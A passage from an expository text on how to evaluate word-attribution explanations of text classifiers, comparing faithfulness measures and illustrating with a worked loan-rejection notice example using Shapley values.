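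A method's resemblance to the test doesn't decide every result. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, leave-one-out scored 0.509 on comprehensiveness, well behind LIME and slightly behind integrated gradients (0.525), although both leave-one-out and the test delete words. A test that removes several words measures joint effects that leave-one-out misses. DecompX, which removes nothing, was the best method in the Yelp comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, ahead of three methods that mask words. The bias toward methods that resemble the test is real, but it is most worrying when the winning method and the test share a replacement rule or when the margin is small.

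The objection also matters less for a sweep over layers. The information bottleneck and Grad-CAM score tokens without removing words, and each sweep uses the same scoring method at every layer. A shared removal rule can therefore give LIME an unfair advantage over layer 9, but is unlikely to give layer 9 that kind of advantage over layer 8.

### Choosing a measure by its use

In response to this disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of highlighted words is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Which measure to use then depends on what people will use the explanation for.

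For text, comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which words to cut to weaken a prediction. Sufficiency suits someone who wants a short extract that still produces the same prediction. Infidelity, with single removals, suits an editor who wants to predict the effect of changing one word. A layer's token order could be good for one of these purposes and poor for another.

Shanklin and colleagues' main case is the notice in which US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for rejecting a loan application. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the estimated risk by 4 (in log-odds), but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect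 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

Different notices score best on the two removal measures. This notice, which lists late payments and inquiries, has the best sufficiency because those two problems alone preserve 5.5 of the total risk of 9.5. A notice listing high credit use and late payments has better comprehensiveness, because correcting those problems would lower the risk by 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries.

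One purpose of the notice is to help applicants improve their record or find errors in it. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. But the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure. This counts in favour of a measure based on what happens when a factor changes.

The purpose still doesn't settle every choice. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so a measure based on single corrections would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat problems that interact. Researchers might also choose whichever use makes their own method look best, which is a good reason to state the use and the measure before running the test.
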